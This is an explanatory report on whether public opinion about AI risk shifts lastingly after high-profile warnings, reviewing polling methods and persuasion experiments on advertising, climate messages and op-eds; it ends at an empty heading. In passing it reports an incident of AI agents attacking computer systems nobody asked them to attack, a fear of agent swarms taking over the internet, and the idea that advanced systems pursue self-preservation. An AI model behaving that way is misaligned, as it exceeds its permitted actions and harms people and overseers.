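# How long public opinion shifts last after high-profile warnings about AI risk

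## The warnings, and how a lasting change of opinion is measured

Since the spring of 2023, scientists, heads of AI companies, politicians and a pope have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm. Several of these warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others focus more on jobs, faked images or the power of the companies. Pollsters and political scientists can study whether such warnings change public opinion and whether the change lasts for months, but their methods are less precise than headlines about polls suggest.

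Most of the evidence is American. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) urge caution about applying findings from North America and Europe elsewhere. People in China and India, for instance, are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons.

### The main warnings

- 22 March 2023: in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, the signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
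- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, confirmed that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the technology's dangers. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he thought scientists should not expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
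- 22 October 2025: in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, among the signers.
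- 25 May 2026: Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) in which, as Brockhaus (2026), in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, reported, he asked society and AI developers for "shared standards of social justice".
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. By the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs came out for a slower pace within nine hours.

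Smaller warnings came between the major ones, particularly in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development (Semafor, *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). In late July, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

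The signers wanted different things. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of fixed length, the extinction statement proposed no policy, and the 2025 statement asked for a prohibition. Amodei signed the extinction statement but wrote in 2026 that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The warnings therefore did not push people towards a single opinion, and a pollster who wants to know whether they worked must first decide which change in opinion would count as success.

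### What a warning might change

A warning could change any of five things, and one can change without the others. Awareness is whether a person has heard of the warning or the danger. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI. A policy preference is what they say government should do about it. Priority, which researchers call salience, is how high people rank AI among the issues that matter to them. Action is what they then do, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or changing their vote.

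Dreksler and colleagues similarly distinguish between what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act, and they stress that one does not translate directly into another. Their database holds about 1,800 AI survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They report that the vast majority of these questions are about what people think, so there is much less evidence about how people act.

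Concern about AI was high before some of the best-known warnings came out. When the Center for AI Safety announced its extinction statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. A figure that high leaves less room for a warning to raise it. A warning might still raise the priority people give the issue, since a person can believe that AI threatens humanity and never think of it when choosing a candidate.

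It is also easy to confuse awareness with concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Learning these ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry about AI presumably read more about its dangers, and a correlation in a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

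A voter who gives AI higher priority may be worried about electricity bills and have no view on extinction. AI was an election issue in the United States in 2026, and ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) tied that partly to the spread of data centers and to alarm about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills.

Signature counts, which campaigners often quote, are very weak evidence about opinion, because most people who sign such a letter probably agreed with it beforehand and nobody knows how many people read it and declined. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures in a PDF that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023, and its web page later showed 31,810. About 87% of those names arrived in the first six weeks, which fits a short burst of attention.

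### Three ways to look for a lasting change

Field's study includes a survey experiment in which each participant was randomly assigned to read one of four texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why researchers fear losing control of AI, Bill Joy's older essay on technological dangers, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about." Field used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

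Because readers are assigned to texts at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. If the people who read Russell end up more worried than those who read the magazine article, the text is the most likely reason. The gap between the groups is the persuasion effect. With 111 people split four ways, each text had about 28 readers. On a single yes-or-no question, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Asking the same people before and after reading makes the estimate much more precise, but the study is still small, and its participants were experts.

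To learn about duration, researchers have to come back to the same people later and measure the gap again. Persistence is the share of the first effect that is still there. One return visit is often not enough, as some invented numbers make clear. Say a message moves its readers 5 points on the day, and two weeks later the gap is 3.5 points, a persistence of 70%. If the effect has a part that stays, P, and a part that fades, F, then its size after t days is

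E(t) = P + F × (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which the fading part falls by half. The 3.5 points fit at least two stories. In one, nothing stays and all 5 points are fading with a half-life of about 27 days. In the other, 2 points stay for good and the other 3 fade with a half-life of 14 days. At twelve weeks the first story predicts a gap of about 0.6 points and the second a gap of about 2. A late follow-up can separate them, though only with thousands of people in each group.

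The conditions that give experiments this clarity are artificial. Everyone in the group gets the message and most presumably read it, whereas outside the survey many people never hear of a warning, or hear it along with a message arguing against it. Some people also drop out before the follow-up. If those who found the topic dull are more likely to leave, and more of them leave one group than the other, the later comparison is biased.

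A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can see who changed their minds. Suppose 10% of people become worried about AI in a given month and 8% stop being worried. Two separate polls would show only a rise of 2 points, while a panel would show that 18% of the public had changed its answer. Researchers can also ask panel members whether they heard about a warning, then compare the change among those who did with the change among those who did not. That comparison gives some evidence of the warning's effect, but people were not randomly assigned to hear it. Those who follow the news closely are more likely to know about an open letter, and also about everything else that happened that month. Repeated questioning can also make people think harder about AI than they otherwise would.

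The repeated cross-section, the most common of the three designs, puts the same question to a new sample each time. It gives the best record of a whole country's opinion over years, and it avoids the problem of people dropping out or tiring of the subject, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. It also depends on pollsters keeping the wording fixed, because results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, as Dreksler and colleagues point out. They name the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the field.

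### Why a before-and-after poll cannot credit a warning

Two polls taken before and after an event reflect the combined effect of everything that happened between them. The second week of September 2026 makes this problem especially severe. Amodei's essay came only days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with pushing the safety debate into public view that week, and describes a surge of public and congressional outrage that began before the essay appeared. The background also included an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A rise in concern between an August poll and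 an October one could therefore be due to the essay, the resignation, the incident or power bills.

The effects of individual warnings in spring 2023 are almost as hard to isolate. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came within ten weeks of one another, just after GPT-4's release, while millions of people were trying capable chatbots for the first time. Longer gaps between polls make the problem worse. A comparison of polls from April and October 2026 spans the encyclical, the June and July calls and the whole September episode.

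The date of a warning can be unclear. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters dates the superintelligence statement 22 September 2025, a month before its public release. Anyone using that date would count an early October poll as taken after the warning, even though almost nobody had heard of the statement by then.

Researchers can narrow down the causes of a rise in concern. They can use several polls from before the warning to check whether concern was already rising, and daily interviews to date a jump to within a day or two. Neither method can separate the warning's effect from the effects of other events on the same day.

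### How small a change can a poll see?

The other difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a warning reaches 40% of adults, and among them the share who call themselves very concerned about AI rises by 5 points. The other 60% do not change. Nationally the rise is

0.40 × 5 = 2 points.

Now suppose a pollster interviews about 1,300 people before the warning and another 1,300 after it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points each time. (For a pure random sample of that size the textbook margin is 2.7 points. Pollsters usually publish a larger one because they weight their samples to match the population, which costs precision; here the 1,300 interviews are worth about 780.) Each poll has its own error, and the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

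√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.95 points.

By the usual standard, a change has to be about 5 points to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. The warning in the example had a real effect, but the pollster would most likely report "no significant change".

Polling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the margin on the change from 4.95 points to 2 takes (4.95 / 2)² ≈ 6.1 times as many people, or roughly 8,000 per poll. Even with samples that large, if the true change is exactly 2 points, the measured change will exceed the margin only about half the time. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which roughly doubles the sample again.

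| True change in the country | People per poll, margin equal to the change | People per poll, 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,300 | about 2,600 |
| 2 points | about 8,000 | about 16,000 |
| 1 point | about 32,000 | about 65,000 |

The bottom row matters most for measuring duration. If half of the 2-point shift has gone a month later, the pollster has to detect a 1-point difference. Pooling six monthly polls of 1,300 on each side of the warning would raise the sample to nearly 8,000 interviews per side. But the "after" figure would then be an average over half a year, in which a short-lived effect can disappear and other news can affect opinion.

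The other two designs work better with the same number of people. In a survey experiment, the whole treated group gets the message, so researchers are looking for a 5-point effect rather than a 2-point one, and two groups of 1,300 are just about enough. In a panel, much of the error cancels because people tend to repeat their earlier answers. If the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.75, the margin on the change halves, to about 2.5 points for 1,300 people. These margins don't include error from badly worded questions or from samples that leave out certain kinds of people.

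Polls are therefore weak evidence of a warning's effect, whether they stay flat afterward or jump 6 points. They are compatible with three views of what warnings do. On the first, a warning changes people's opinions for a few days or weeks, and then they drift back to roughly where they were. On the second, part of each shift lasts, so the effects of repeated warnings add up. On the third, warnings matter much less than party cues (signals from party leaders about what their supporters should think) and people's own experience of AI.

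## The view that the effect fades within weeks

The argument that a warning changes opinion only briefly rests mostly on research on political persuasion, especially studies of television advertising and of messages about climate change. Researchers measured opinion repeatedly after a message, and in most of the studies they chose at random who received it, which is impossible with an open letter already in the newspapers. They typically found a clear effect at first and a much smaller one a week or two later.

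### A randomized advertising campaign in Texas

In early 2006, during Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign, four political scientists randomly chose when his television advertisements would start in each part of the state and how often they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. The experiment used about $2 million of television and radio time.

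The ads ran over three weeks in January in 20 media markets (areas whose households receive the same local stations), and the researchers randomized the schedule in 18 of them. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes the procedure in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. The researchers grouped markets with similar populations and randomly assigned each market a starting week. Among markets with the same starting week, they also randomly assigned the amount of airtime. Markets where the ads had not yet started served as the comparison. Every day, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen voters in each market and asked whom they would vote for, without mentioning the ads.

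In the main ad, which gave viewers little information, Perry praised the people of Texas over pictures of landscapes, schools and doctors' offices. Even so, the heaviest television schedule improved his standing by about 6 points. The average gain was 4.73 points in the weeks when the ads ran and −0.17 points in the following week, so no measurable effect remained. Radio ads had no significant effect at any time. J-PAL calculates that the heaviest television schedule, which cost about $3 million a week, persuaded some 700,000 people for less than $5 each, but adds that little of the effect might remain a week or two later.

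Because the ads were scheduled at random, they are by far the most likely cause of the rise, and their end is the most likely cause of the fall. The experiment is less informative about exactly how fast the effect faded. With only eighteen markets, it could have missed a remaining effect of a point or so, and a weekly average can't show whether the effect lasted one day or six.

### Half-lives of a few days

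Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effect of campaign ads declines. They used surveys that interviewed a new sample every day during an election campaign, and matched each respondent with the ads that had run in their media market up to that day. They had about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential election, and 3,002 respondents in nine markets from the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. Most of the 2006 respondents voted in all three races.

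Campaigns advertise where they think it will help, not at random, so the researchers adjusted for party loyalty, earlier voting in the county, the week, the media market and other factors. Presidential ads had no effect on the 7% of respondents in 2000 who said they never watched television news, as one would expect if the ads themselves caused the changes.

Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect of a campaign ad had a half-life of about four days in the 2000 presidential race and one to two days in the 2006 races. In 2000, an ad viewing on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as a viewing at some point in the previous six weeks, and between 5% and 10% of an ad's effect remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races, they found essentially no effect after about five days, although few candidates had advertised early enough for them to measure a longer-lasting effect. When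 they repeated the analysis on the 2012 presidential election, the half-life was about three days.

These half-lives depend on the curve the researchers fitted. With the same data from 2000, an exponential curve, which falls by a fixed proportion each day, gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens, gave 2 days. The steep curves fitted slightly better and agreed with a simpler comparison of ads from different weeks. The finding that most of the effect disappears quickly is therefore more secure than any particular half-life.

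Hill and colleagues also simulated a six-week campaign in which households saw two ads a day from one candidate and one a day from the other. In a presidential race, the first candidate gained about 2.9 points by Election Day, roughly half from the last week's ads and half from the remaining effect of the previous five weeks' ads. In the smaller races the gain was about as large, 2.6 points, but there was no sign that the early weeks' ads contributed. The researchers conclude that votes in these smaller races can be "rented" but not bought. They mention Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million on the 2010 race for governor of California against Jerry Brown's $25 million. She advertised heavily over the summer and led until mid-September, but lost soundly.

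Short-lived opinions still affected how people voted. Using county election returns from 2000, the researchers found that ads aired the day before the vote had about 28 times as much effect, per viewing, as ads from the previous six weeks. A shift that lasts four days can therefore matter a great deal if the election falls within those days. Warnings about AI rarely come just before a deadline like an election, and a legislature may need a year to pass a bill.

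They also found two cases in which a larger initial effect faded faster, which should make campaigners wary of a large jump in the first poll after a warning. An ad's initial effect was about five times larger in the 2006 races than in the presidential race, and it disappeared faster. Less educated voters likewise moved more at first than moderately educated voters and moved back sooner. Kalla and Broockman, political scientists who study campaign contact with voters, similarly warn campaigns not to trust early signs of success, because voters have often forgotten early persuasion efforts by Election Day.

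### Science reporting and skeptical replies

Advertising might be a special case, since viewers know that someone has paid to persuade them. News articles about climate science are closer to what people read when scientists warn about AI. In an experiment published in 2022, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested how long the effect of climate articles lasts. They randomly assigned articles to Americans over several rounds of a panel, and 2,898 people were still taking part in the fourth round.

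Immediately after reading science coverage, people held more accurate beliefs about climate change and were more supportive of government action, even if they were Republicans or rejected the idea that humans are warming the planet. Both effects declined over the later rounds. Porter called the gains "fleeting" in *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, an article on the university news site GW Today.

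Some participants also read opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science. Porter said these left the benefits of science coverage "all but eliminated". Republicans were more likely than Democrats to reject the scientific consensus after reading them. Articles about the conflict between the parties over climate policy did not undo the gains. This report calls a direct argument against the science, like those in the opinion pieces, a counter-message.

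Experiments with other kinds of news have produced similar declines. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a study by de Vreese (2004) in which people who saw news that treated the enlargement of the European Union as a contest of political tactics became more cynical about politics than people who saw news about the issues. The difference was 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but only 0.02 a week later. In Communication Currents, researchers reported a slower decline in their own study. A single news article still influenced readers after two weeks but not after six, and reading several articles still affected people's opinions four weeks after the last one.

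Not every experiment fits this pattern. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* reports that much of the effect of animated videos about renewable energy remained after three weeks, and *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports that some effects of the 2014 campaign for governor of Texas were durable.

### One message against three

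Campaigners could respond by repeating the message. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested this by surveying a panel of 2,588 people five times. Some participants received one persuasive message about climate change and others three, either two days or a week apart. The researchers followed them for up to ten weeks after the first message.

One week after treatment, 32% of the effect remained among people who had received one message and 83% among people who had received three. The extra messages made the effect last longer without making it larger. By eight weeks, the two groups no longer differed. The researchers found no backlash against the messages and no difference between supporters of different parties.

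The first two percentages are easy to read as persistence. The last one is harder. According to the abstract, "6%-8% of individuals" remained persuaded after eight weeks, and as worded that is a share of people. It could mean 6% to 8% of everyone who received a message. But the one-message group had already lost all but 32% of its effect after a week, so for 6% of all recipients to be still persuaded much later, the first effect would have to have been at least

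6 / 0.32 ≈ 19 points.

That would be about four times the average effect of the Texas ads, which is implausibly large for one message on a subject as familiar as climate change. The figure may instead mean 6% to 8% of the people the messages initially persuaded. This reading is close to a measure of persistence and makes the three percentages comparable. The calculation below assumes this second reading and is unreliable if that reading is wrong.

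Dividing the earlier formula for a partly lasting effect by the effect's size on the first day gives its persistence after t days:

R(t) = a + (1 − a) × 2^(−t/h)

where a is the lasting share and h is again the half-life. The view that warnings fade amounts to the claim that a is close to zero and h is a matter of days or weeks.

For the one-message group, take a as 7%, the middle of the reported range. After seven days the formula has to give 32%:

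0.07 + 0.93 × 2^(−7/h) = 0.32

so 2^(−7/h) = 0.25 / 0.93 ≈ 0.27, and h ≈ 3.7 days. That is close to the four days that Hill and colleagues found for presidential ads, and the lasting share is also inside their range of 5% to 10%. The agreement between a television campaign and a climate experiment is striking, though two measured points can always be fitted with two free numbers, so the data do not test the shape of the curve.

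In the three-message group, the same method fails.

| Group | Left after one week | Half-life that fits, if 7% lasts | Predicted after eight weeks | Reported after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 32% | 3.7 days | 7% | 6–8% |
| Three messages | 83% | 24 days | 25% | 6–8% |

The model fits poorly even with the lasting share set to zero, because it still predicts about 23% at eight weeks. At the first week's rate of decay, the effect would take about 100 days to fall to 7%, which is longer than the 70-day study. The effect in the three-message group must have faded slowly at first and faster later, the reverse of the pattern in the advertising data.

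Repetition may have kept the arguments fresh in people's minds for a time without making their opinions firmer. This would explain a long delay followed by a full decline, but the experiment did not test it directly.

### Why effects fade

Hill and colleagues attribute most of the decline to forgetting. They draw on a distinction between two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge a message as they receive it and adjust a running tally, which they keep after forgetting the details. Others form an opinion only when an interviewer asks for one, using whatever comes to mind, so a message affects their answer only while they remember it. If most people respond to political messages in the second way, a message should have a large effect that soon disappears and a small one that lasts.

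In one of the experiments that Hill and colleagues review, Chong and Druckman (2011) gave people strong arguments about urban growth and questioned them again 21 days later. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared, except among the small number who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through. In another, Mitchell (2012) gave people one new position of a fictitious candidate each week, and each time they judged the candidate mainly on the latest position.

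If forgetting causes the decline, reminders should slow it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested this with messages that prepare people in advance for a misleading claim. In the first study, participants saw a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagree about global warming, either immediately after the preparatory message or about 10 or 30 days later. Some received the same message again on day 10 as a booster. As the title indicates, boosters aimed at memory prolonged the protection.

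Counter-messages can also make an effect fade, and they call for a reply to the opposing argument rather than the reminder that would help someone who has forgotten the article. Both forgetting and counter-messages were at work in the climate experiment by Nyhan, Porter and Wood, where the gains declined over time and skeptical opinion pieces reduced them further. Hill and colleagues note that most advertising in close election races cancels out the other side's. A candidate whose lead disappears may therefore have lost it to the opponent's ads.

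Some of the initial effect may not be a change of opinion. People who have just read an article about the dangers of climate change as part of a survey can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and may give it out of politeness. Weeks later, without the article in front of them, they feel less pressure to do so. Suppose a message appears to move people 5 points, 2 of which are politeness, and a month later the politeness has disappeared and 1.5 points remain. Measured persistence is 30%, but half of the real change is still there. The psychologists Cook and Flay worried in 1978 that much of what researchers called attitude change was an "elastic" shift in how people responded to the situation.

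Politeness cannot explain the decline in Texas, because the interviewers never mentioned the ads, or the county returns from 2000, because those are votes. It is a more plausible explanation in experiments where people read a text and answer questions about it immediately.

A gap between two groups can also close because the comparison group catches up. If everyone hears about the same danger on the news a month later, the people who read about it early no longer stand out, even if none of them has returned to their earlier view. A follow-up survey about AI in 2026, when the subject was constantly in the news, would have this problem.

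### How much a warning resembles an advertisement

Most people probably encounter a single warning, such as an open letter, only briefly, in a headline or a minute of television, and have no particular reason to think about it carefully. The closest parallel to an expert warning in the review by Hill and colleagues is a one-time government report on the finances of Social Security, the American public pension system. That report had no lasting effect on opinion.

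Other differences between election ads and AI warnings could work in either direction. By the autumn of an election year, most voters have chosen a side and ads sway mainly the undecided. In 2023 many people had probably not formed a firm opinion about AI risk, so a warning might have moved more of them. But Hill and colleagues suspect that the effects of ads faded faster in the smaller races of 2006 because voters cared less about those races. If the same is true of AI, a warning would easily worry people who had given the subject little thought, but they would soon forget it.

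The greatest difference is that a major warning keeps producing news after the day it is published. Journalists interview the signers, officials respond, and other people issue their own warnings, as the heads of the biggest labs did within hours of Amodei's essay in September 2026. Hill and colleagues stress that a continuous flow of messages can sustain an effect even when the effect of each message would fade on its own. They give presidential debates as a possible example. In one study, a debate's effect on voters lasted for all ten days the researcher examined, perhaps because the media kept discussing who had won.

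But continued coverage does not guarantee a lasting change. Reports of American casualties in Iraq reduced support for the war, and one study that Hill and colleagues cite found that the drop lasted about 30 days. From another study, they estimate a half-life of about 30 days. That half-life is several times longer than for advertising, but still short compared with the time it takes to write a law.

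A hypothetical example shows how much a small lasting share of each effect can matter. Suppose news about a warning raises concern by half a point every day for six weeks, the daily effects add up, and each fades with a half-life of four days. If nothing lasts, concern is about 3.1 points higher when the coverage ends and only 0.3 points higher two weeks later. If 7% of each day's effect lasts, the rise is about 4.4 points when the coverage ends and 1.7 points two weeks later. That is almost 40% of the peak, although the other 93% of each day's effect still fades with a four-day half-life. An ordinary pair of polls would not detect the difference between these two cases.

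The calculation assumes that the effects of separate messages add up, but in the climate panel they did not. Three messages shifted opinion no more than one did, and the shift that remained after eight weeks was no larger. If warnings about AI work the same way, six weeks of coverage would delay the decline, but the shift that remained would be about the same size as after a single day of coverage.

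## The view that part of the effect stays and repeated warnings add to it

The presidential ads of 2000 and the single climate messages each kept between 5% and 10% of their initial effect after several weeks. In other experiments, where people read a whole argument, closer to half of the effect remained. If warnings about AI work like those arguments, each one would leave a small shift in public opinion, and a series of them could add up to a large shift even though about half of every jump in the polls disappears.

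### Eighteen experiments, ten days later

The broadest evidence comes from *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, by Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock. It reports 18 survey experiments, four new and fourteen repeats of other researchers' work. Participants answered the same questions immediately after a message and again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained.

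How much of the effect lasted varied widely. Among participants who saw research on whether the death penalty deters crime, 93% of the effect remained. A question about gun control that stressed either public safety or individual rights had a strong effect that day but none ten days later.

Coppock explains such differences with a model in which an opinion is a sum of considerations, each multiplied by the weight a person gives it. Take someone whose opinion of a policy depends on two considerations, A and B:

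0.5A + 0.2B

In Coppock's invented example, a message that only emphasizes A raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A message with new information leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a third consideration, C, with a weight of 0.3. Ten days later, the weight on A has fallen to 0.6, so a third of the increase remains. The weight on C has fallen to 0.2, so two thirds of that effect remains.

The example depends on the assumption that people drop a new emphasis sooner than a new fact. To test it, Coppock sorted the 18 experiments by how long he expected their effects to last. He registered his predictions for ten of them in advance. In hindsight, he would have moved three experiments to a different group, but he kept the original sorting.

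| Coppock's prediction | Typical message | Share of the effect left after about ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persistence | A politician's endorsement, a reminder of national identity | 18% |
| Moderate persistence | A reworded question, a short news story | 34% |
| Strong persistence | Research findings, a detailed argument | 58% |

The size of the first effect made no difference to its persistence. On this evidence, a warning's effect would last longest among people who learn something from it. For example, an article explaining why researchers worry about losing control of AI would teach something to people who have never heard the argument, while another open letter would only remind people who already know it.

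However, Coppock ran 15 of the 18 experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and only three on a nationally representative panel. He also ran those three on Mechanical Turk, so the results can be compared directly. Arguments about free trade kept 49% of their initial effect on Mechanical Turk and 12% in the national sample. For senators' statements about the budget the figures were 60% and 21%, and for news stories about political polarization 22% and 28%. The average across the three pairs, with more weight on the more precise results, is about 40% on Mechanical Turk and 22% nationally. The gap falls just short of statistical significance, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to the public.

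### Newspaper op-eds after a month

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) followed people for thirty days. Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, reported that the researchers recruited 3,567 people online and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five groups that each read a newspaper opinion piece. The pieces were about Amtrak (the American passenger railway), veterans, climate, Wall Street and a flat tax. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they argued for libertarian positions. The researchers also ran a second experiment on a sample of elites.

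Everyone answered questions on all five subjects. People who had read about the flat tax changed their views on it but hardly at all on the other four subjects, so they were responding to the argument and not just becoming more agreeable. The shifts on the day were 10 to 20 percentage points and differed little between supporters of the two parties.

After ten days, 52.1% of that shift remained. After thirty days, 50.0% remained, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same proportion every ten days, only about 14% (0.521 cubed) would have remained by day thirty. Coppock told the alumni magazine that the lasting shifts were "very weird", since earlier research had not accounted for them.

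Applying the decay formula used earlier for the climate panel to these two figures gives a lasting share of about 50% and a half-life of about two days for the rest. The half-life is rough, because it depends on a 2-point gap between two figures that each have a standard error of 2.4. Still, the part of an op-ed's effect that fades seems to do so about as fast as a campaign ad's effect. The lasting share is much larger for the op-ed, at about 50% compared with 7% for the ad.

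Op-eds also compare well on cost. *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) reports an estimated cost of 50 cents to $3 for each mind changed. The Texas television ads also cost less than $5 per person persuaded, but their effect was gone a week later. *Errata*, a later note on the op-ed article, lists ten corrections, none of which changes a conclusion.

The experiment is limited evidence about warnings on AI, partly because it covered only a month. At the rate of decline measured between day ten and day thirty, the remaining half of the effect would itself shrink by half in about eleven months, but the experiment can't distinguish that rate from no decline at all. The participants also read an entire article, not just a headline. And Amtrak is seldom in the news, so few of them would have come across a counter-message in the following weeks, whereas in 2026 AI is in the news often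 enough that people who read a warning are likely to see one.

However, the subject alone doesn't explain why the climate panel lost so much more, because one of the five op-eds was also about climate and its effect followed the same pattern as the other four.

### Articles and clips from partisan news

Newspaper op-eds are unusually dense arguments. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) used short items closer to everyday news, in the style of right-leaning Fox News and left-leaning MSNBC. They picked issues that had supporters and opponents in both parties, because they expected people to be more open to persuasion on them.

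Their first experiment, in November 2017, was about legalizing marijuana. It surveyed people three times, a week apart, starting with 7,385 and ending with 4,501. Some participants were randomly assigned an article from Fox against legalization, one from MSNBC in favor, or one about grocery shopping. The Fox article's effect on opinion was 0.13 standard deviations on the same day, about the same a week later, and 0.21 after two weeks. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) The MSNBC article had no detectable effect at any point.

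In the second survey, the participants behind the Fox result chose another article for themselves. The later figures may include that article's influence, so they don't establish that the effect grew.

The next two experiments, in July 2021, avoided that complication by showing people a message once and asking again about a week later. The issue was whether the government should break up big technology companies, the closest topic to AI policy in this group of studies. Participants marked which of nine companies they thought regulators should break up.

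| What people saw | Change in companies marked, same day | Change about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox articles | −0.21 | about 0 |
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |

Persistence in the separate rows ranges from zero to more than 100%, mostly because such estimates are noisy. The absolute sizes of the four effects add up to 1.17 companies on the day and about 0.58 a week later, so about half remained, in line with Coppock's results. But fewer than four in ten of the people who read the articles came back for the second survey, and one follow-up after a week isn't enough to tell whether the remaining half would last or keep halving every seven days.

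Baum and colleagues noticed that effects on answers about particular companies lasted better than effects on a combined score of general attitudes toward the industry. If that applies to AI, a warning attached to a specific proposal might have a more lasting effect than one that only raises alarm. The evidence for this is thin, since the pattern comes from one policy issue.

### What a famous messenger adds

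A famous name gets a warning into the news, so more people hear it. Psychologists have studied since the mid-20th century whether the source of a message also makes it more convincing, and for how long. In the usual experiment, everyone reads the same text, but some participants believe it comes from a trustworthy expert and others from someone with poor credentials.

*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from such experiments, covering about 4,500 people. Immediately after reading, people given the expert's version agreed with the text more than the other group did, by 0.35 standard deviations. About two weeks later, the difference was 0.21. The average reader of the expert's version therefore agreed with the text more strongly than 64% of the other group at first, and more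 strongly than 58% later.

| Readers | Expert's lead at once | Lead about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Earlier opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| No earlier opinion, message seen once | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| No earlier opinion, message repeated | 0.53 | 0.37 |

People relied on the messenger most when they had nothing else to judge by, and the messenger's advantage also faded fastest in those cases. When the experimenters repeated the message, readers had more chance to take in the argument. The messenger then made less difference at first, but more of that difference lasted.

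The effect of the argument lasted longer than the effect of the source's name. Some of the experiments included a group that read the text with no source, and persuasion in those groups fell by only 0.07 standard deviations over the same period, a decline that chance could explain. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found in an overlapping set of studies that a text from a credible source was no more persuasive than the same text without one. They suspect that readers assume an unnamed author is trustworthy. A respected name may therefore do little more than keep readers from distrusting an argument.

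Coppock's experiments support this. When participants learned only which answer most economists favored, 15% of the effect remained ten days later. Endorsements by politicians left no measurable effect, though that estimate was very imprecise. The May 2023 extinction statement was much like the message about economists, since it was a single sentence with a list of impressive signatures and gave no reasons. Its direct effect on readers probably wore off sooner than a long essay's would have among the few people who read long essays.

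### Can a warning gain force later?

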